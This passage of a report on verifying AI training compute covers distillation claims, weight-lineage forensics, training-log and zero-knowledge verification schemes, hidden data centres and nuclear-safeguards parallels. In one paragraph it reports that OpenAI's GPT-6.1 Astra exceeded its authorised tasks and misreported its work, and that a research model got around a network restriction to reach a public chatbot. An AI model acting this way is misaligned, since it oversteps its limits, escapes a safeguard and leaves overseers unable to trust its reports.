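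Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected all of these claims as unfounded accusations and smears and attributed China's AI to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry answered none of the allegations about individual companies. The Next Web reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. It also reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, though their silence is weak evidence either way.

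American developers also train models on competitors' output. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had done so with OpenAI's.

### How much distillation could explain

The advisory's figures imply roughly a thousand tokens per request. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to about 13 billion tokens and DeepSeek's 150,000 to about 150 million. V4-Pro was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 2,500 times the larger amount. Distilled answers on this scale could not replace pre-training, but they could matter a great deal in post-training, where a small number of good examples can change how a model reasons. The GPT-5 case shows how much computing better post-training can save.

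The exchanges Anthropic counted between DeepSeek and Claude look too few to explain a large anomaly, but the count excludes GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which the advisory alleges DeepSeek also used.

Anthropic's argument that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips has limited support. One training pass over 13 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of V3's size, or roughly an hour on the 2,048 chips that trained V3. A developer that used Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning would need many more chip-hours, so the argument may hold for that use. In either case, a distiller could produce a surprisingly good model without owning any undeclared chips, because an American company had already paid to train the teacher.

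### Telling distillation from hidden computing

The provider's records are the best evidence that distillation took place. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs in CISA's advisory, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A busy software company could trigger some of these signs, and companies that resell access mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Even a perfect record would show who collected the answers but not how much they improved a particular model.

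Model outputs are weaker evidence. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude or repeats Claude's phrasing may have been trained on Claude's answers, but it may instead have learned to do this from the web, where chatbot text is now common.

An examiner with both the model's weights and the provider's records could run a stronger test. She could compare the probability the model assigns to the exact answers a suspected account received with the probability it assigns to fresh answers from the same teacher model to the same questions. If the developer trained on the recorded answers, the model should tend to assign them a higher probability. Such tests are often unreliable for a single text but improve when the examiner pools thousands. Anthropic has the records, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish weights, so someone could try this now.

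Providers could also plant evidence. The agencies suggest that providers secretly alter their responses to confirmed distillers to make the data less useful. If a provider put a distinctive, harmless quirk in its responses to one group of accounts, such as an unusual order of steps in a certain kind of proof, and the quirk later appeared in a released model, the link between the accounts and the model would be hard to explain away. This works only if the provider notices the campaign in time, and The Next Web warns that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers.

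The pattern of scores might distinguish distillation from extra pre-training more directly. Distillation should help most with the skills the developer targeted, which in Anthropic's account were mainly coding, reasoning and tool use. Extra pre-training should help more evenly, including with obscure facts that no one would think to ask a teacher model about. If the developer also publishes the base model (the version before post-training), the examiner can test it separately. An unexpectedly strong base model would be harder to explain by distilled reasoning. But it would not prove hidden computing, because Qwen3-30B-A3B's base model scored very close to Qwen2.5-72B's with about a tenth of the compute.

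None of these tests can clear a developer, since a company could distil Claude and also hide a training run. The teacher could also be the company's own model. DeepSeek trained V4 from specialist models that it built itself, and a state could do the same with a large model that it never declared or released. A small, fully declared student would then have much of the undeclared model's ability. Proof of distillation would then be evidence of the violation, provided the examiner could identify the teacher.

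## Can leaked or anonymous weights be traced to their developer?

A model that leaks or is found on a captured computer may carry a false name or none at all. An examiner can often identify the published model that the weights descend from. If she finds none, she has to infer the developer from clues that other developers could share or copy.

Whether the weights derive from a known model affects how much computing an investigator should suspect. A fine-tuned copy may have needed very little computing from its last developer, but a frontier-sized model with no known relative means that somebody carried out an entire training run, possibly an undeclared one.

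### What an examiner can compare

The simplest way to compare two models is to treat each one's weights as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang et al., 2025) used this method to compare Meta's Llama 2 with its descendants. Vicuna, fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, scored 0.9985. Code Llama, which Meta trained on a further 500 billion tokens, scored only 0.69.

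A developer who wants to hide a copy can also reorder the weights so that the model behaves the same but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Some methods therefore compare quantities that reordering doesn't change, such as how widely the values in each matrix are spread. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect scores for a comparison method that takes under 30 seconds on an Nvidia 3090, a gaming card. At that speed, one card could check a leaked model against a thousand candidates in about eight hours.

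The published files also show the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Both are weak evidence of origin, because developers freely copy published designs. A model can also descend from one with a different architecture. For example, Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE by converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts.

The examiner can also compare how models behave. Finlayson's lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives two models the same text and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's input–output behaviour into a short code, so that related models have similar codes. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies the model behind an online service from single-token answers.

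Behaviour can distinguish even very similar models. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell which model had written a text, in some cases even when the models differed only in random seed. But models can also behave alike because they learned from similar data or from the same teacher. Finlayson sums this up as "Similarity is not provenance" and lists telling fine-tuning from distillation as an open problem.

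Developers can also mark a model in advance, for example by training it to give a particular strange answer to a secret question. If a leaked model gives that answer, its origin is hard to dispute. Such marks help a company recognise its own stolen model, but they are little use against a developer hiding a training run, who has no reason to plant one or to reveal the question.

### SeedPrints

Tong and colleagues looked for a mark that developers don't have to plant. They found that even before training, a model is more likely to produce some tokens than others, and that its random starting weights determine which ones. Training changes these biases enormously but leaves a faint trace of them.

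Their test compares a suspected parent and a suspected descendant in several steps:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs, which are lists of random numbers instead of real text, so that neither model can have memorised them.
2. Find the outputs that each model scores lowest on average, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these outputs, rank the inputs by how strongly each model prefers it relative to the others, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.
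4. Compare all these correlations with ones calculated from pure random noise. If they are higher, with a p-value below 0.01, declare the models related.

After training, the average correlation with the starting model was only about 0.006, which is no larger than chance would typically produce for a single output with 10,000 inputs. The test works only because it pools many outputs. A related paper, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), uses the outputs a model prefers most and is meant for cases where an examiner has two trained models but no copy of the starting weights.

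Tong and colleagues checked whether the trace came from the starting weights by training small 12-layer models on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. The test linked each trained model to its own starting weights and to no others. On a benchmark of 58 public models, including fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled versions, it achieved an AUC of 0.992, meaning that a randomly chosen descendant would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model 99.2% of the time.

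The evidence gets weaker as a descendant receives more training. The p-value was about 10^-96 for Vicuna but 0.002 for Code Llama. A p-value of 0.002 is convincing if the examiner already suspected Llama 2 and tested no other model. An examiner who compared Code Llama with 1,159 candidates would expect two or three unrelated ones to match as well by chance. Code Llama's 500 billion tokens of extra training were the most of any descendant tested, and DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 66 times as many.

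### The accusation against Huawei

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-2.5 14B. If so, Huawei's statement that it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips was false, and Alibaba did part of the computing behind it.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of the weights in four kinds of attention matrix in every layer, which gives four curves per model, each with one point per layer. After rescaling, the curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, whereas most pairs in a set of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' weights outside the attention matrices also had similar patterns.

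Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and labelled it properly (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it doesn't show that it reused the weights.

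The accusers later deleted their analysis from GitHub. Their identity is also unclear, since the paper lists six names but zhangxinyue describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Anyone can repeat the calculation on the public weights, so the method matters more than who the accusers were.

A serious weakness of this method is that two curves can easily rise and fall together by coincidence. Each curve has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Unrelated models often score 0.5 or more on this measure, so the baseline for unrelated models is well above zero.

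Tong and colleagues tested the same measure on models whose origins they knew. They took a small model trained on web text and made two versions of it, one trained further on children's stories and the other on computer code. They did the same with a second model that had started from a different seed, then compared all four versions with the first model as it was before the further training.

| Model compared with the original | Truth | Spread-of-weights correlation (HonestAGI's measure) | Cosine similarity of all weights | SeedPrints p-value |
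|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, continued on stories | Descendant | 1.000 | 0.999 | about 0 |
| Second model, continued on stories | Unrelated | 0.950 | 0.332 | 0.943 |
| Original, continued on code | Descendant | 0.489 | 0.585 | about 0 |
| Second model, continued on code | Unrelated | 0.445 | 0.301 | 0.732 |

On HonestAGI's measure, an unrelated model scored 0.950, higher than the 0.927 used as evidence against Huawei, while a true descendant scored only 0.489. The experiment shows that a score as high as Huawei's can occur without copying. It doesn't show how often large models from different companies would reach 0.927, because the models tested were small and had learned from the same web text.

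Yoon and colleagues also argue that their fingerprint survives very long training, because Pangu still resembles Qwen after Huawei trained it on 13 trillion tokens. This assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which is the claim they set out to prove. Their results for models with documented parents are better evidence, but they show only that descendants score high. The accusation also requires unrelated models to score low.

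The same measure scored 0.995 on the 58-model benchmark, slightly better than SeedPrints. A benchmark made up mostly of ordinary fine-tuned copies and clearly different models is too easy to expose the problem. In the ICLR version of their abstract, Tong and colleagues warn that such evaluations may give "a false sense of safety".

Following earlier work, Tong and colleagues counted a cosine score above 0.8 as a match, so they recorded the code-trained descendant's 0.585 as a miss. But the two unrelated models scored 0.30 and 0.33. An examiner who had looked at those scores first would have seen that 0.585 was unusually high and got all four cases right.

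The evidence published in 2025 therefore leaves the Pangu accusation unproven. Running SeedPrints on Pangu and Qwen would be a better test, although a negative result would mean little after 13 trillion tokens of training. Huawei could settle the question by letting someone it trusts inspect its training logs and early checkpoints. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) presents another test for shared weights, but says the method "is not designed to make direct accusations against any entity".

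### Solar Open and GLM

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 involved an even simpler error. The head of Sionic AI, a start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The claim was damaging because Upstage was in a government programme for models built from scratch in Korea. The main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the two models' layer-normalization weights, a small group of weights that rescale the values passing through each layer.

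These weights are normally all positive and of similar size, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If the values in both lists have average μ and standard deviation σ, and the lists are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity will be about

μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²)

When σ is a fifth of μ, this comes to 0.96. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them removes the effect, so unrelated lists score near zero. Comparing GLM with a few models that nobody suspected would also have revealed the effect.

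Upstage opened its training records to outside experts at a public session, and the accuser apologised. An honest developer can clear itself this way within days if it has kept its logs and saved versions of the model and is willing to show them. A developer with a secret training run may have the same records but refuse to show them.

### A test on documented families

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, checked two methods for tracing a model's lineage against lineages that developers have disclosed. Cisco's tool compares weights, and VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs. The study used Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models.

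For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models belonged to the Qwen family. They checked the nearest 15 of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and the nearest 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
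| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order, which would be very unlikely by chance. In VAIL's test, Google's models had no more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average and Meta's had far fewer, so the result isn't simply due to the large number of Qwen models.

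Cisco's measure would be of little use for tracing a single anonymous model. Nemotron models built on Qwen had between one and five Qwen models among their 15 neighbours, and so did those built on Nvidia's own weights. The two groups differ on average, but a score of 20 percent (three of 15) would not show which group a model belonged to. SeedPrints and direct weight comparison are better for tracing one model because they test one suspected parent at a time.

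Nvidia's own models had more Qwen neighbours than average in VAIL's test but not in Cisco's. The researchers suggest that Nvidia may have trained them partly on text generated by Qwen, which would affect their behaviour without any shared weights. They could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues. If their explanation is right, disagreement between the two kinds of test might help an examiner tell a fine-tuned copy from a distilled model.

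### When no known model matches

Lineage tests need a parent model to compare with. If a company or state trained a model from new random weights and never released a related one, every comparison will correctly come back negative. A copy that was disguised well enough would also test negative.

The examiner can still look for a developer's habits, since the tokenizer, the names of spare tokens and the exact shape of the layers may resemble a particular company's earlier models. Finlayson suggests that weights might also reveal the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. The Muon optimizer, for example, evens out the size of each update across different directions, which might leave a recognisable pattern. Nobody had studied this when he gave the lecture in April 2026. Even if such a pattern exists, it would not identify the developer by itself, because any developer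 can adopt a published optimizer.

Reusing a seed is a more specific habit. DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, released 16 months apart, share one. V4-Flash's starting values are in a different order, so it did not inherit V3's weights. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's engineers reused a setting in their training program. If an anonymous model had that seed, DeepSeek would be an obvious suspect.

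The strength of this clue depends on how many other developers use the same seed. Programmers often leave a seed at its default value or pick a popular one such as 42. If one developer in a hundred uses DeepSeek's seed, finding it is a hundred times more likely if DeepSeek made the model than if some other developer did. If half of them use it, finding it is only twice as likely. DePue's method could be used to list the seeds in other companies' models, which would show how common DeepSeek's seed is.

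The seed is also easy to fake, because anyone who repeats DePue's search can find DeepSeek's seed and start a new model with it. A match in weights is harder to fake, because the forger would have to start from DeepSeek's real weights. The forged model would then descend from a DeepSeek model, even though DeepSeek had no part in making it.

### A parent is not a culprit

A lineage test identifies a model's ancestor, but the people who trained or released the latest version may have no connection with the ancestor's developer. At least 27 Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen, for example, but Alibaba didn't make them. Chang and colleagues therefore treat who released a model and where its weights came from as separate questions.

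The "miqu" leak of January 2024 shows that a leaked model can involve several parties. An anonymous user posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, a closed model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. A perfect lineage test on the weights would have pointed to Meta, which made Llama 2, although Mistral trained the leaked model and a customer's employee released it.

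Outsiders linked the model to Mistral by comparing answers, but the confirmation came from Mistral. A company that had trained a model in breach of a treaty would have strong reasons not to confirm it was the developer, so investigators would need other evidence, such as the website's upload records or files found alongside the weights.

Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. If a developer gives each customer a differently marked copy, it can also tell which customer's copy leaked, although not which employee took it. An investigator can do this only if the developer has kept a list of marks and recipients and shares it.

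## What can be learned about models that are never released?

Nearly every method described so far needs a copy of the weights. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, an examiner can't search for surviving starting values, count active parameters or test for a shared parent. Examiners therefore can't use weight analysis on models from most of the leading American companies or, presumably, on any model that a state has trained in secret.

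### Why the worst cases are the least visible

Companies publish weights to win users, recruits and a reputation, none of which matter to a secret programme. A state that had broken a treaty by training a large model would have good reasons not to publish it, since doing so would give its rivals a free copy, show them how far it had advanced and provide evidence of the breach.

Suppose that forensic methods catch nine violations in ten when the weights are public, but violators publish only one model in twenty. The methods would then catch 4.5 percent of all violations. A state that cheated once would still have a clean record 95.5 percent of the time, so a clean record would be weak evidence of honesty.

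This selection effect also affects which companies come under suspicion. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs. A treaty that relied on weight analysis would expose the Chinese companies to checks that their American competitors escaped, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept that. The treaty would also discourage openness, because a developer worried about fingerprints in its weights could stop publishing them.

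Several of the most advanced models of 2026 were out of reach in this way.

| What outsiders received | Example | What they could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Every number in the model |
| Answers, for approved organisations only | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | The model's behaviour |
| Selected results | The unreleased OpenAI model behind the mathematics manuscripts of October | The manuscripts OpenAI chose to publish |
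| No access | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | OpenAI's account of its own tests |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan after the model went beyond its authorised tasks in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI was also training a separate research model. Outsiders learned of it only because it got around a network restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, which OpenAI disclosed five days later (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

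Keeping a model private is not in itself a violation. But if a company under constant press attention can have several advanced models that no outsider can examine, a military laboratory could presumably hide more.

### What the indirect routes yield

Customers can test a closed model, but not one that was never released. An investigator could use test scores to make a rough estimate of training compute, with large errors like those in the GPT-5 case. The investigator would need to choose the questions, so published results such as the mathematics manuscripts are less useful. They show that the model can produce work of that standard but not how often it failed.

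The model's answers won't reveal which chips trained it. Rounding errors might in principle show which type of chip is running the model, but Cankaya's checker needs the weights to calculate what each type should produce. The model may also have been trained on different chips from the ones that run it for customers.

A hidden model can leave traces in a released one. If the developer trains the hidden model's weights further and publishes the result, some of the original starting values may survive, and DePue's search could find them. Tests might also show that two published models with the same hidden ancestor are related. If the developer distils the hidden model into a new one, the new model has its own starting values, so its weights hold no trace of the chips that trained the hidden model.

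OpenAI is still refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, and the work could shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Customers may therefore end up using a descendant of the shelved model, but they would see only the descendant's answers.

A leaked copy would allow all the usual tests, although, as with miqu, somebody would first have to establish whose model it was.

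People who worked on a training run can supply facts that the weights don't contain, such as where the chips were and how many earlier runs failed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using human sources within a year. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer split its work among small clusters. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source.

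Intelligence claims and weight analysis can complement each other. Before V4's release, an American official said that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips, which the official believed were in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. DePue's study later supported the claim that DeepSeek had used Blackwells but could not test the claim about their location.

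Inspectors who obtained the weights on site would learn the most, especially if they also got checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. An early checkpoint should be closer to the weights' starting values than the finished model is. Checkpoints also commonly record the number of training steps completed. Multiplying that number by the tokens per step gives the token count, the biggest unknown in the compute estimate. But the owner could hand over files from a different model, so inspectors need a way to verify that the model in the files was trained on the machines they are inspecting.

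### Logging a run while it happens

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed creating that link in advance:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves the part of the model in its memory and records a hash, a short code that no other data would in practice produce.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing the training data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. It must show that this transcript leads to the saved snapshots. A verifier repeats short stretches of the training on a cluster that both sides trust, so the developer's data stay confidential.
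3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners. Inspectors then examine chips drawn from it at random.

Inspectors need to examine only a sample because a large run uses many chips. If a share q of an owner's chips hold evidence of the run, the number to inspect for a probability p of finding at least one is

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

A run of 10^25 FLOP over 30 days would occupy about 3,900 H100s at full speed, or 3.9 percent of a stock of 100,000. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so 95 percent of the chips in the run would save at least one that month. About 3.7 percent of the stock would then hold a snapshot from the run, and inspectors would need to examine just over 60 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of catching it. A snapshot doesn't show how far the run went afterwards, so the 90 percent figure applies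 only to runs at least twice the permitted size.

Several parties could also pool their chips so that each contributed only a small share. Shavit proposes countering this by having inspectors sample chips from the whole world's stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates this would take about 232,000 inspections a year. He thinks 232 inspectors could do them, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

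Some parts of the scheme don't exist yet. A well-funded cheat could fool any existing transcript check, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Some chips would have to be exempt until software can reliably distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. The developer would have to run approved software, store many terabytes of records and let inspectors handle its chips.

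### Proving which data trained a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed part of the missing transcript check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They found that a language model is better at predicting text it has just trained on than comparable text it has never seen, and that this advantage then fades. A verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the data the developer claims to have used just before saving that checkpoint. If the advantage doesn't peak at that checkpoint, the record is suspect.

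Their protocol also requires the developer to derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a small number it chooses. Changing a single bit of the data would change both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the developer can't easily invent a more innocent-looking dataset afterwards.

A developer could try to hide computing by training a model in secret, then presenting its last checkpoints as the continuation of a smaller, declared run. When Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the weights jumped abruptly where the two runs joined, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data declared for training before that point. They also tried blending one set of weights gradually into another, which avoids an abrupt jump. The blended checkpoints still failed the memorization test, because no real training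 had produced them. The new tests add about 1.3 percent to the computing a run requires.

The protocol is worse at detecting undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Adding 50 percent more text to one stretch of training moved the weights far enough to look suspicious, as did adding just 5 percent of a different kind of text, but modest additions to a few stretches could escape notice. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until training is under way. The main experiments used a model with 124 million weights trained on 8.8 billion tokens, about 1/3,750 of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

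The developer must also give the verifier its data, code and weights, which few would do for a rival government. A newer proposal avoids this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. Baker and colleagues had reported that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think an increase of 2 to 10 percent is achievable.

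Under one proposed design, the developer publishes hashes of its data, model design and starting weights before training. Devices on the cables between machines record hashes of the traffic, and the chips record hashes of intermediate results. An auditor then picks training steps at random and asks the developer to prove that the declared procedure produced those records. The developer would generate these compute-heavy proofs only for the steps the auditor picked.

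A working prototype is expected to take about three years, and the overall cost has been estimated but not measured. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't verify a training run like DeepSeek-V3's.

### Duties to report internal use

Existing laws require much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of these models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so a foreign government could not use them to check an American company.

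The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on self-reporting.

The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. Its preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems an arms-control inspector would most want to know about.

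### A data centre outside every scheme

Most of these schemes assume that the verifier knows where the computing takes place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) makes the same assumption. It proposes hashing all traffic entering and leaving a data centre and later matching it to declared work.

| Scheme | What the developer must do | What happens if a party hides the whole data centre |
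|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Log snapshots, keep transcripts, admit chip inspectors | Inspectors may notice if the party can't produce a chip listed in the directory; unlisted chips escape |
| Choi and colleagues | Disclose data, code and checkpoints | The verifier receives no transcript to test |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Commit to the run in advance, accept recording devices, answer challenges | The auditor has no commitments or traffic to check |
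| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | Let the verifier record traffic and later account for it | The proposal explicitly excludes this case |
| California and EU rules | Report on its own models | The authority receives no report |

The usefulness of these records therefore depends on finding hidden sites by other means. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can usually find an unconcealed site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment rarely seen on buildings that small. The cooling for a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

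Koopmanschap and Barten think that searchers can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals the site. At 35 percent utilization, the smaller cluster could do 10^26 FLOP in about eleven months and the larger one in about five weeks. A state might therefore hide a run above any of the thresholds in the earlier examples. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

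Electricity records may not help either. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

Controls built into the chips would still apply in a hidden building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals under which a large training run could start only after every required party had approved it cryptographically. But Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. He relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards, which they can't do at a site they don't know about.

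Chip tracking offers a more practical limit. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty accounted for every new chip from the factory onwards, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty took effect. In China alone, that search would have to find enough smuggled chips for six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing.

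## What do nuclear forensics and environmental sampling show about this kind of evidence?

A treaty that tracked every new chip would still have to deal with whatever a party had hidden before it signed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, faced this problem in North Korea in 1992. Its inspectors compared the country's account of its past with traces in the material, and they later did the same in Iran and Syria. A model examiner similarly compares a developer's account of a training run with the model's weights.

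### Swipes, isotopes and clocks

In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a glove box, a machine or a wall, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium and plutonium. Handling nuclear material nearly always releases a little of it, and the IAEA can detect amounts below a trillionth of a gram. According to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, such swipes helped disprove Iraq's cover stories for its weapons programme.

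Nuclear forensics means examining such material to work out how it was made. The main clues are isotopes, versions of an element whose atoms differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a particle with 54 percent must have been enriched. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent, and uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched.

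Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and the longer the fuel stays in, the larger the share of it that is plutonium-240. A state has to separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Reprocessing doesn't change the proportions of the isotopes, so separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have matching proportions if they came from the same fuel.

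One isotope also works as a clock. Half of any amount of plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, then

years since reprocessing ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

A sample with 5 americium atoms per 100 of plutonium-241 is about one year old, and one with 16 per 100 is about three.

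Inspectors also keep accounts. A state reports its stock of nuclear material and every change to it, and inspectors calculate what is missing:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and declared losses − closing stock

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes one such gap. Iran had imported 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment centrifuges process, and inspectors found 1.9 kg missing from two small cylinders. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer heat. A few months later it admitted using the material to test centrifuges.

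The gap was 0.2 percent of the import, whereas estimates of a model's training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Better methods would narrow that difference in precision but not close it, because an experiment uses up uranium, while a company that secretly trains a model has as many chips afterwards as before.

### North Korea's 100 grams

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but accepted full inspections only in April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), the country's officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in the spring of 1990. A crude bomb would need far more. The officials said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

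Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and swiped the insides of the glove boxes where workers had handled the purified product. The operators weren't equipped to sample the most radioactive waste and had to improvise. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States then found three things that did not fit the report:

1. The americium on the swipes pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.
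2. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea had presented, so some of it came from other fuel.
3. The fuel had spent longer under irradiation than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

In a briefing to members of the UN Security Council, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that didn't match and said there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993).

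North Korea explained the discrepancies by saying that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements in the glove boxes.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from a small research reactor, the amount was at most a few tens of grams. If it had taken fuel from the main reactor, the amount could be several kilograms. Albright, who also used information from intelligence agencies, thought that North Korea might have 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons. The innocent and alarming explanations therefore implied amounts that differed about a hundredfold, while DePue's widest range for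 a Blackwell cluster spans a factor of 18.

The volume of waste could narrow the estimate of how much plutonium was separated. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. The waste from several kilograms would have filled a good-sized building or a large set of tanks.

### Two buried sites and a refusal

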